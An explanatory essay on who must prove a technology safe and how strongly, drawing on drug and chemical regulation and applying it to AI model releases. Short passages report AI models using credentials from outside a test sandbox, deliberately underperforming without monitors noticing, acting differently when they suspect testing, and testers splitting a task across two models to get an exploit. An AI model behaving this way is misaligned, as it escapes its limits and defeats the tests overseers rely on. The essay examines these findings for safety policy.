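# Evidence that a complex technology is safe: burden of proof, standards of proof and independent verification

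## What a safety claim says

A safety claim is a statement that a system, used in stated conditions, causes harm no more often or severely than a stated limit. Drug companies make such claims about medicines, manufacturers make them about chemicals and aircraft, and AI companies now make them about the models they release. Many supposed safety claims lack most of the necessary conditions and limits. For example, no trial could confirm or refute the claim "This pill does not damage the heart" as it stands, because it doesn't specify the type of damage, how often it occurs, which patients take the pill, or the dose and duration.

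The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to define acceptable cardiovascular risk for new diabetes drugs. In 2007 a pooled analysis of trials raised the concern that Avandia (rosiglitazone), a widely used diabetes drug, could increase the risk of heart attack. The agency responded in 2008 by recommending that makers of new diabetes drugs run trials that measured cardiovascular risk (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). The measure was the risk ratio, which is the rate of cardiovascular events among patients on the drug divided by the rate among patients on a comparison treatment. Because a trial can only estimate that ratio, statisticians calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true value in about 95 trials out of 100. The top of the range had to be below 1.8 before approval, and below 1.3 before a company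 could conclude that the drug brought no unacceptable increase in risk. Both limits appear in the questions for the FDA's *Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee (EMDAC) Meeting* (2018), at which outside advisers reviewed the policy.

Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 comparable patients have such an event each year. The company must then rule out more than 6 extra events per 1,000 patients a year under the 1.3 limit, and more than 16 under the 1.8 limit. These limits specify the harm and the rate. The FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), a draft guidance that replaced the 2008 policy, is more explicit about the population and the conditions of use. It calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials, with at least 500 patients on the drug for two years or more. The trials should include at least 500 patients with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600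 with established cardiovascular disease and 600 over 65, because many people who will take the drug are old or have these diseases.

The claim "This model will not help build a weapon" needs the same treatment. The AI company Anthropic attempts this in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A system card is the report an AI company publishes about a model's tests and risks at release. Anthropic separates two kinds of help. The first is significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using known types of chemical or biological weapon. The second is replacing the few world-class specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a novel one. Anthropic treats the model as capable of the first and relies on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, to keep the risk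 "low, but still not negligible". It concluded that the model is not yet capable of the second.

So the claim specifies a harm and a set of users, but no rate. "Low" is compatible with almost any observation short of a catastrophe, so an outsider cannot tell what evidence would contradict it. Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) made a similar complaint about the next version's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic reported better scores on biological tasks and judged them too low to cross its threshold, without making clear what score would have crossed it. In fairness to Anthropic, the FDA could set a figure like 1.3 because heart attacks are common enough to count, and nobody has a comparable record of weapons built with AI.

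A model's measured safety can depend heavily on the conditions of use. Anthropic put the same harmful requests to Fable 5.1 in two settings. Through the interface that software developers use, with no standing instructions from the company, 94.67% of the replies were harmless. On the consumer website, where the company's instructions precede every conversation, 99.53% were. About 53 replies in 1,000 therefore gave some help in the first setting and about 5 in 1,000 in the second, an elevenfold difference. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged replies discouraged the act they described. Even so, a claim about "the model" that doesn't name the setting could refer to either rate.

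### Hazard, risk and acceptable risk

*Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. That probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether something goes wrong, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so something can be safe and still carry hazards. The guide advises writers of standards to avoid "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

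People easily confuse hazard with risk, and cancer classifications are the usual example. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat in Group 1, its top category, together with tobacco. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that the categories reflect how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how likely cancer is at a particular level of exposure. Smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon, as Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* points out, although the agency is about equally sure that both can cause cancer.

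Most tests of what an AI model can do are hazard findings in this sense. If a test shows that a model can plan difficult laboratory work on viruses, its developer has found a potential source of harm. How often harm follows depends on who has access, whether the filters stop them and what else an attacker would need. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone with strict filters and Mythos to vetted organisations with looser ones. The hazard is therefore the same, though the risk may differ. ISO/IEC rank guards of this kind below removing the hazard by design, since experience has shown that even good guards fail or that people get round them.

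Acceptable risk, which ISO/IEC treat as a synonym of tolerable risk, is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Experiments can't determine this level. The FDA chose its limit of 1.3, and it could have chosen 1.2 or 1.5 on the same science, though that would have changed how many patients and how much money and time were needed. ISO/IEC include cost-effectiveness among the factors to consider, and they ask for the level to be reviewed when better technology makes a lower risk affordable.

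### A claim about absence

Evidence that a drug works consists of events, such as patients recovering, whereas a safety claim is that harmful events do not happen, or happen rarely enough. This makes the evidence hard to interpret, because a test with no harmful events may mean that the system is safe, or that the test was too small or checked for the wrong problems.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a one-page note by the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), is the standard statement of the problem. Its main example is a trial comparing the drug octreotide with sclerotherapy, an injection procedure, for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences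 in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

The investigators had learned little from the trial. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. If the treatments were equal, the trial therefore had about a 95% chance of finding no significant difference. Altman and Bland report that if the difference the investigators cared about was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of reaching significance, so it again had a 95% chance of finding nothing. Because the result was equally likely either way, it could not favour one possibility over the other. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting the difference would have missed it only 10% of the time. A finding of no significant difference from that trial would have been nine and a half times as likely if the treatments were equal as if the difference was real, so it would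 have been good evidence against the difference.

Likewise, any clean result supports a safety claim to the extent that the test would probably have exposed the harm if it existed. Larger tests can detect rarer harms. After n independent trials with no event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). But even a large test can miss harms that its method of collecting data tends not to record. For example, burglary counts drawn from insurance claims may show zeros in poor districts because few people there have insurance, and a naive analyst would take those districts for safe places to live (Basiri and Brunsdon 2022, *Missing data as data*). *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* (Loke, Price and Herxheimer 2007) notes that investigators who go through a checklist of possible side effects find substantially more of them than investigators who wait for reports.

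AI companies publish many statements of this form. Anthropic states that it has not found evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and a critical one would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack and effective across many tasks. The weight of this statement depends on how thoroughly testers searched. Among others, the testing firm Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours, and 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts. These tests are good evidence against a weakness that a skilled person would find in a week or two, but much weaker evidence about what thousands of users will find in a year. Anthropic itself does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

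### Two errors and three questions

Anyone who rules on a safety claim can make two kinds of error. False assurance is accepting an unsafe system as safe, and false alarm is rejecting or delaying a safe one. With the same evidence, a stricter rule reduces false assurances but increases false alarms. Only better evidence reduces both. Anthropic's tests show a small-scale example of this trade-off. On the consumer website, Fable 5.1 gave fewer harmful answers than in the other setting, but it refused 0.34% of harmless requests, compared with none in the other setting.

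False alarms tend to be the less visible of the two errors, because nobody can point to the patient whom a missing drug would have saved. The FDA's diabetes policy is a mixed case. It prompted a decade of expensive trials, none of which had found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood supply) by 2020, when the agency withdrew the blanket requirement. But some of the drugs turned out to reduce cardiovascular events, and the FDA credits the trials with showing that companies can usefully study sicker patients. Nobody could have known in 2008 how the trials would turn out.

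Any claim raises three further questions, which people often confuse in disputes about safety. The burden of proof determines which party must supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing or inconclusive. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for people to accept the claim. Independent verification is checking by a party that does not gain from the answer and has enough access to discover if the claim is false.

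A dispute from November 2026 shows how the burden of proof alone can decide whether a safety claim succeeds. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for models that double the pace of its own AI progress. When it released Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model fell short of this threshold. Mowshowitz objected, citing an estimate of a 1.88-fold speed-up with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the interval includes 2, whichever side has the burden of proof fails, whether that is Anthropic trying to show that the speed-up is below 2 or a critic trying to show that it is above 2. The day after the release, Anthropic said in an update to its share-offering prospectus that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models.

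### Why complex systems are harder

An engineer can calculate the load at which a steel beam will bend, test a few beams and trust the theory for the loads in between. Drugs and AI models have no comparable theory, so safety claims about them rest on extrapolation from what testers observed to what will happen in real use. The International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts, describes model behaviour as "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

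Tests can miss failures, most obviously rare ones. Loke and colleagues warn that trial reports are unlikely to contain new, rare or long-term side effects, and that many trials exclude the patients most likely to suffer them. Tests can also miss failures that arise from interactions. Trajectory Labs could not get a working attack out of Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions its testers split a task into innocent-looking pieces and obtained a working exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. Tests of Fable 5.1 by itself could not have revealed this combination. How much Fable 5.1 contributed is uncertain, though, since Anthropic expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided.

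The way a technology is used also changes, and with AI the product itself changes. A pill keeps its formula for decades, but Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks after Mythos 5.1 and behaves differently. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on more than 1,800 scenarios in which Anthropic placed each model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

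That may be a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a pill's chemistry doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it. OpenAI reports a related weakness in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors noticing.

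### How AI companies test and release their models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Before releasing one, a company normally works from its safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework. Staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do or tends to do, often on a version without trained-in refusals that could mask its abilities. They also commission red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. If the results reach a threshold in the framework, the company adds safeguards or restricts access, and it publishes a system card with the release. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.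 The company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model.

The evaluations range from automatic scoring to expert opinion. In the biological part of Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company considers any score above 0.80 notable. Specialists also tried to plan an attack with the model's help and rated that help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Of three chemists, two compared the model to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. Anthropic's staff then had to use these results to decide yes or no on each threshold.

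The company ran most of the tests itself. Outside organisations also took part, and for the next version these included the UK government's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit evaluator METR. In most places, no law requires any of this testing. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that many companies have published voluntary frameworks, but only a limited number of jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a formal requirement.

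## Who has to show what

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for a new technology. It determines whether the product stays off the market until someone shows that it is safe, or can be sold until someone shows that it is dangerous.

### How the default settles a case

The same evidence and the same standard of proof can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose that regulators have set a limit on the harm a new product may do, and that everyone who has seen the evidence puts the probability that the product stays within it at 70%. The standard of proof is 95%. If the developer must show that the product stays within the limit, the product can't be sold yet, because 70% is too low. If the regulator must show that the product exceeds the limit, it goes on sale, because the probability of that is only 30%.

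The burden settles the matter in this way for any probability of safety between 5% and 95%. Below 5% both rules keep the product off the market, and above 95% both rules allow it. More generally, if the threshold is *t*, the burden alone determines the outcome whenever the probability of safety lies between 1 − *t* and *t*. With a threshold of 60%, that range covers only 20 percentage points, and at 50% it shrinks to an exact tie. So a demand for very strong evidence is cautious only if the developer has to supply it. When the regulator has to supply it, the same demand lets nearly everything through. (How high the threshold should be depends on what each kind of error costs, which is a separate question.)

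In the model, the evidence is fixed, but the burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. Under the first rule, a developer at 70% has a good reason to pay for another trial, because a favourable result may let it sell. Under the second rule, it is already selling, so another trial can only hurt it.

A law can also divide the burden between companies and regulators. Companies may have to submit their evidence but be free to sell if no official objects by a deadline. American drug law worked this way for 24 years.

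### Drugs: from seizure to approval

Before 1938 the US government bore almost the whole burden of proof on drug safety. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, then sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

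Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal, and nobody had a duty to check whether a medicine was safe. The FDA could seize the product only because the name "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency could not have brought a charge. Ballentine adds that a few simple animal tests would have revealed the danger, and that medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

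Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before marketing it. However, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, so a company could still market its drug if the agency did nothing.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was soon on the market in more than 40 countries. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired pharmacologist and physician. It was the second she had reviewed, and her supervisors expected sleeping pills to be easy to review (WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026)). Kelsey couldn't show that thalidomide was dangerous, but she objected that the clinical evidence was thin and that data on long-term toxicity were missing. She repeatedly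 found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. By the autumn of 1961 foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases eventually appeared worldwide. The FDA identified 17 in the United States, where Merrell had distributed the drug to nearly 20,000 patients without approval.

The American system's default favoured Merrell, although people usually tell this story as a triumph of that system. A less stubborn reviewer with the same evidence would probably have let the 60 days run out. In 1962 Congress replaced automatic approval with a requirement that the FDA approve each new drug. Companies now had to supply substantial evidence that a drug worked, in addition to evidence that it was safe. Between 1938 and 1962 they had not had to show effectiveness, except in some cases where a proven treatment for a deadly disease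 already existed. When the FDA later reviewed the drugs it had let through in those years, it concluded that about a third were ineffective.

### Chemicals: the opposite default

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) lets the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that present an "unreasonable risk". *Chemical Regulation* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the act puts the burden of proof on the agency. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the EPA began its reviews in 1979. Before ordering tests on one of them, the agency had to show that existing data were insufficient. It also had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. The agency often struggled to meet these requirements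 without already having test data.

Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, testimony by a director of the audit office, describes the results after three decades:

- The EPA had required testing for only about 200 existing chemicals, and a single testing rule could take from 2 to 10 years.
- Companies notified the agency of about 700 new chemicals a year, and 85% of the notices contained no health or safety test data.
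- The agency had restricted five existing chemicals since 1976.

Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and took more than a year, and companies generally did not run them voluntarily. Most of the untested chemicals may be harmless, but the law gave manufacturers no reason to test them.

Asbestos was different, since nobody seriously doubted that it caused cancer. After ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies, the EPA banned almost all uses in 1989. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the accounting method, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the ban out. The law required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" adequate measure, so the judges held that it had to show that every milder option, such as warning labels or stricter workplace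 rules, would fall short. The agency had compared having no new rules with having no asbestos, and had done few calculations for the options in between.

The court had a point about some products. Banning asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each, and some likely substitutes for asbestos were also carcinogens. But the ruling meant that evidence of serious harm was not enough to meet the EPA's burden. Rothschild (2024) writes that lawyers long considered the act a dead letter. As of 2009, the agency had not completed another ban or limit under the same section.

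Congress changed the default for new chemicals in 2016. Under the old law, a company could start selling a chemical after a 90-day review even if the EPA had made no decision about its safety, according to a summary by the law firm K&L Gates. Now the agency must make an affirmative finding first. For chemicals already in use, the EPA decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and considers cost only when deciding how to respond, according to its *Highlights of Key Provisions in the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. The reform also made it easier to order tests, but it set no standard package of tests that every new chemical must pass.

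Under the new default, slow reviews delay products, including safe ones, whereas under the old rule they exposed the public to unexamined chemicals. The GAO found that the EPA typically met the 90-day limit in less than 10% of the new-chemical reviews it completed from 2017 to 2022.

For existing chemicals the EPA still has to make the case, and two rulings in the autumn of 2026 show how uncertain its position is. In September the Fifth Circuit struck down the agency's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent. The judges held that the act authorises nothing like a precautionary principle and that "unreasonable risk" must leave room for some risk. They also objected that the EPA had based its short-term exposure limit on a single study of 12 people and had assumed that workers do not use protective equipment properly (Mondaq, *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For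 Methylene Chloride*). In November the same court left in place a 2024 ban on the remaining uses of chrysotile, the one type of asbestos still in use, making it the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal (Gelman, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, 2026). But the judges did not consider whether the EPA's evidence was good enough, because they dismissed the case after finding that none of the challengers had shown it had the right to sue (*Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, 2026).

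The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, came into force in 2007 and makes companies generally responsible for safety. Article 5 of the consolidated text, *No data, no market* (2014), bars companies from making or selling a substance that requires registration until they have registered it. To register a substance, a company must supply information on its properties and effects, and the requirements grow with the volume produced. For chemicals of "very high concern", a company needs permission for each use. It must show that it can control the risk adequately or, failing that, that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists.

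Europe's rule makes companies supply data, but the data are not always good. When German federal agencies checked the files for the highest-volume chemicals in 2018, they found that about a third did not meet the requirements. Even when companies must supply the evidence, someone else still has to check it.

### When the developer rules on its own case

Since 1958, American law has required a company to get the FDA's approval for a new food additive before selling it. Substances that qualified experts "generally recognise as safe" are exempt, a category meant for ingredients such as vinegar and salt. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient is exempt, and under a rule the FDA finalised in 2016 it doesn't have to tell the agency. In theory the company bears the burden of proof, but it also decides whether it has met that burden. In 2013 Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451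 such decisions that companies had voluntarily reported, and found that all of them were made by an employee of the manufacturer, an employee of a consulting firm, or a panel chosen by one of the two. In March 2025 the health secretary told the FDA to explore closing this route.

The burden of proof can also move without any change in the rules. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the rubber seals in the booster joints would be too stiff to hold back hot gas. The seals had suffered the worst damage on the coldest previous launch, but some had also been damaged in warm weather. NASA managers criticized the recommendation, Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves, and the company withdrew it.

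The contractor normally had to show that the space shuttle was safe to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of its engineers, told the presidential commission on the Challenger accident that his side had instead been expected to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe. Mixed data about the seals would normally have meant a delay, but because the burden of proof was reversed, the managers approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

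### The case for putting the burden on AI developers

For most AI systems the default is release. *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, a study from the AI Now Institute, observes that few systems in the United States undergo any standardised evaluation before they go on sale, and that regulators tend to step in after harm has occurred. Journalists, outside researchers and whistleblowers often have to find the problem first. The burden of proof can also fall on outside testers whom a company invites in before a release. If everyone understands that the model will be released unless the testers find something alarming, the testers have to show that it is unsafe, usually with less time and access than the company's own staff.

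Those who want to reverse the burden of proof make three main arguments. First, the developer holds most of the relevant information. It knows how it trained the model, can test versions without safeguards, and can examine the model's internal workings. Second, the developer collects the revenue from a release, while much of the possible harm, such as an attack with a weapon that a model helped to design, would fall on people who never used the product. Third, as described above, a company that has to show safety before it can sell will pay for research into how to show it. I find the third argument the most persuasive, given what happened with chemicals.

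*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes that regulators list the main risks to society and set a limit for each, and that developers have to show that their activities stay below those limits. The examples include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. Developers could use evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, and about their own organisation, such as its information security. The proposal follows nuclear regulation, in which reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Unlike the reactor figure, the AI examples have no time period or unit. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each model and companies release 100 models, the total risk could reach about 1 in 1,000.

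### Objections and replies

Critics often answer that nobody can meet this burden, so imposing it would effectively ban AI development. If no developer of a powerful model can exceed 70%, a 95% threshold keeps every such model off the market. Supporters can reply that many models would pass easily, because their developers can show that the models lack the ability to do the harm in question. They can also point to drug regulation, where the FDA credits the 1962 law with prompting many companies to set up rigorous research programmes, including controlled trials, for the first time.

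But the method of the controlled trial already existed in 1962. *Affirmative safety* concedes that, as of 2024, research into the internal workings of models had produced nothing that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. The objection therefore seems largely right for the most capable models if the standard of proof is very high. Supporters would say that a system should wait if nobody can show it is safe. The two sides then disagree more about the standard of proof than about the burden.

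A related worry is that regulators would need a test that companies can pass, and would settle for whatever was available. A model that recognises the test and behaves well during it could then pass while remaining dangerous, and companies would have little reason to look further once passing counted as showing that a model was safe. This is a reason to let regulators accept several kinds of evidence and revise what they ask for, but not to leave the burden of proof with outsiders, who would have to rely on the same tests.

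Some people who accept the general idea would prefer the phrase "burden of evidence", since nobody can prove a model safe the way a mathematician proves a theorem. That is fair, although legal proof has never required certainty. But "burden of evidence" suggests that a developer has done its duty once it has handed something over, such as a statement that testers spent a certain sum and found no problems. Companies also had to hand over evidence under the 1938 drug law, and a drug could still reach the market by default when that evidence was weak.

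The objection with the most data behind it is that delay leads to deaths. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law. He argued that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. But Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that drug research had also become much less productive in Britain, though the decline was steeper in the United States, so the law probably caused only part of the fall.

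In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues later estimated that quicker access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs reviewed under the scheme and later withdrawn. These figures support Peltzman's concern about delay, and they also show that a government can shorten delays by hiring more reviewers while companies keep the burden of proof.

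Delay would be a bigger problem for AI than for drugs. A 90-day review of Mythos 5.1, for example, would have ended after Mythos 5.2 was ready. Strict rules could also hold back careful developers while less careful ones, perhaps in other countries, go ahead. A national rule can bind every company that sells in that country, but it can't control what happens elsewhere. However, a drug's risks fall mainly on the patients who may benefit from it, whereas a failure of a powerful AI system could harm people who had no say. A false assurance of safety is therefore worse for AI, which is a reason to accept more delay for AI than for drugs of similar benefit.

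Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell make a different argument in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They doubt that approval regulation, in which a government licenses a product on the basis of required experiments, would suit frontier models if lawmakers simply copied it across:

- The product is hard to define. A drug is a particular substance at a particular dose, while other companies can modify an AI model, connect it to tools and build it into their own products.
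- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the harms.
- The harms may spread from one system or user to others.
- Many different actors share the work of building and deploying a system.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing, but they suggest that governments first learn from other forms of AI regulation and from better testing. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* adds that premarket approval could turn into box-ticking or fall under the influence of the companies it covers. These are good arguments against copying the FDA's procedures, but they don't settle who should bear the burden of proof. Developers could be required to justify each major release, including new tools and new settings, without applying for anything like a drug licence.

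### Who must show that rules are needed?

Before any of this can become law, somebody has to show that a law is worth having. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to the wider movement for evidence-based policy in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is essential, but warn that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect some risks, and note that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used similar language to delay regulation. They propose that the first rules should aim to produce evidence about risks.

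Both papers call for governments to help create the evidence, but they differ over what should happen while it is missing. The history of TSCA supports Casper and colleagues on this point, because the EPA had to produce evidence of risk before it could require the tests that would have supplied it. A duty on developers to test and disclose needs much less justification than a ban, and a government that waits for proof of harm before imposing even that duty may never get the proof. However, the asbestos case shows that a ban may not survive in court if the government skips over milder measures.

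### What AI laws ask developers to show

As of December 2026, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to putting the burden on developers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce risks to society, and report serious incidents. They don't need approval before release. Companies that sign the act's voluntary code of practice also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on it. But each company defines its own criteria for "acceptable". This resembles the system for self-affirmed food ingredients, except that the regulator receives the report and can demand more information or restrict the model.

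The act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Providers will have to show before sale that these systems meet a list of requirements, though in most cases they will carry out the assessment themselves. These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

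California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no limit on how risky a model can be, so a company could release a dangerous model and still comply, provided that it described the risks frankly and its framework allowed the release.

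New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. Even the original version would have left much of the burden of proof with the state, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that the risk was unreasonable. The EPA has faced roughly the same task with chemicals since 1976.

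The US federal government has moved away from such requirements. An October 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

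## How sure is sure enough

After settling who must supply the evidence, a regulator must decide how much is enough. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *L* the loss if it is, and *B* the benefit of allowing it. The regulator should accept the product when the expected loss, *p* × *L*, is smaller than *B*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/*L*. If the loss would be 200 times the benefit, the probability of harm must be below 1 in 200.

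This version counts the benefit even when the product turns out to be harmful. If a harmful product brings no benefit, the threshold becomes *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is almost the same when *L* is much larger than *B* (1 in 201 in the example). A 95% standard of proof tolerates a 5% probability of harm, so by this formula anyone who defends it is treating a false assurance as 19 times as bad as a false alarm (*L* = 19*B*).

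Regulators can also wait for more evidence, in which case the benefit of selling now is only what people would lose during the delay. Suppose a product would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, and would do damage worth 1,000 in its first year if it is harmful. If the only alternative is a permanent ban, the regulator should accept a probability of harm of up to 10%. If a one-year trial would settle the question, selling the product now gains only one year's benefit, and the limit falls to 1%. A product with a 5% probability of harm should therefore go into the trial rather than be sold now or banned permanently.

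### Whose values set the threshold?

No experiment can measure how bad a death from a side effect is compared with a death that an unavailable drug would have prevented. In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued more broadly that value judgments are part of a scientist's job. He reasoned that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, we would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

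In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should only assign probabilities and leave the people who act on those probabilities to weigh the consequences. The same finding can bear on many decisions. A chemical's toxicity may matter to makers of both ship paint and toys, and no single threshold for accepting the finding would suit both.

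Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) is about the choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. In one of her cases, on the toxic pollutant dioxin, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. An expert who worries more about missing a carcinogen than about needless regulation has a reason to count the borderline cases, and an expert with the opposite priority has a reason not to.

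In a 2005 trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, investigators recorded 14 bladder tumours among 2,605 patients on the drug and 6 among 2,633 on placebo. They judged that 11 of the tumours had appeared too early for the drug to have caused them, which left 6 against 3, a difference that chance could easily produce. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, put the early tumours back, removed one benign tumour from the placebo group, and got a risk ratio of 2.83, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 7.85. They call this conclusive proof, which is too strong for an interval that starts at 1.02. But whether the trial showed a statistically significant increase in risk depended on which tumours were counted.

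Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good aim, because investigators can publish both counts and let the regulator choose. It works less well when one company runs the tests, decides which results count as failures and decides whether to release the product, as AI developers usually do.

### The standard for a drug's benefit

The clearest legal standard of proof in medicine concerns whether a drug works. Since 1962, US law has required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims when used as the label directs.

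The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for drug companies, summarises what makes a trial adequate and well controlled:

- It has a control, such as patients who take a placebo, another treatment or a different dose, so that investigators can separate the drug's effect from recovery that would have happened anyway.
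- It assigns patients to groups in a way that limits bias, usually at random, so that the healthier ones don't all end up on the drug.
- It takes steps against biased observation, such as hiding from patients and doctors who is taking what.
- It measures a well-defined and reliable outcome.
- It uses suitable statistical methods, which the investigators should choose in advance.

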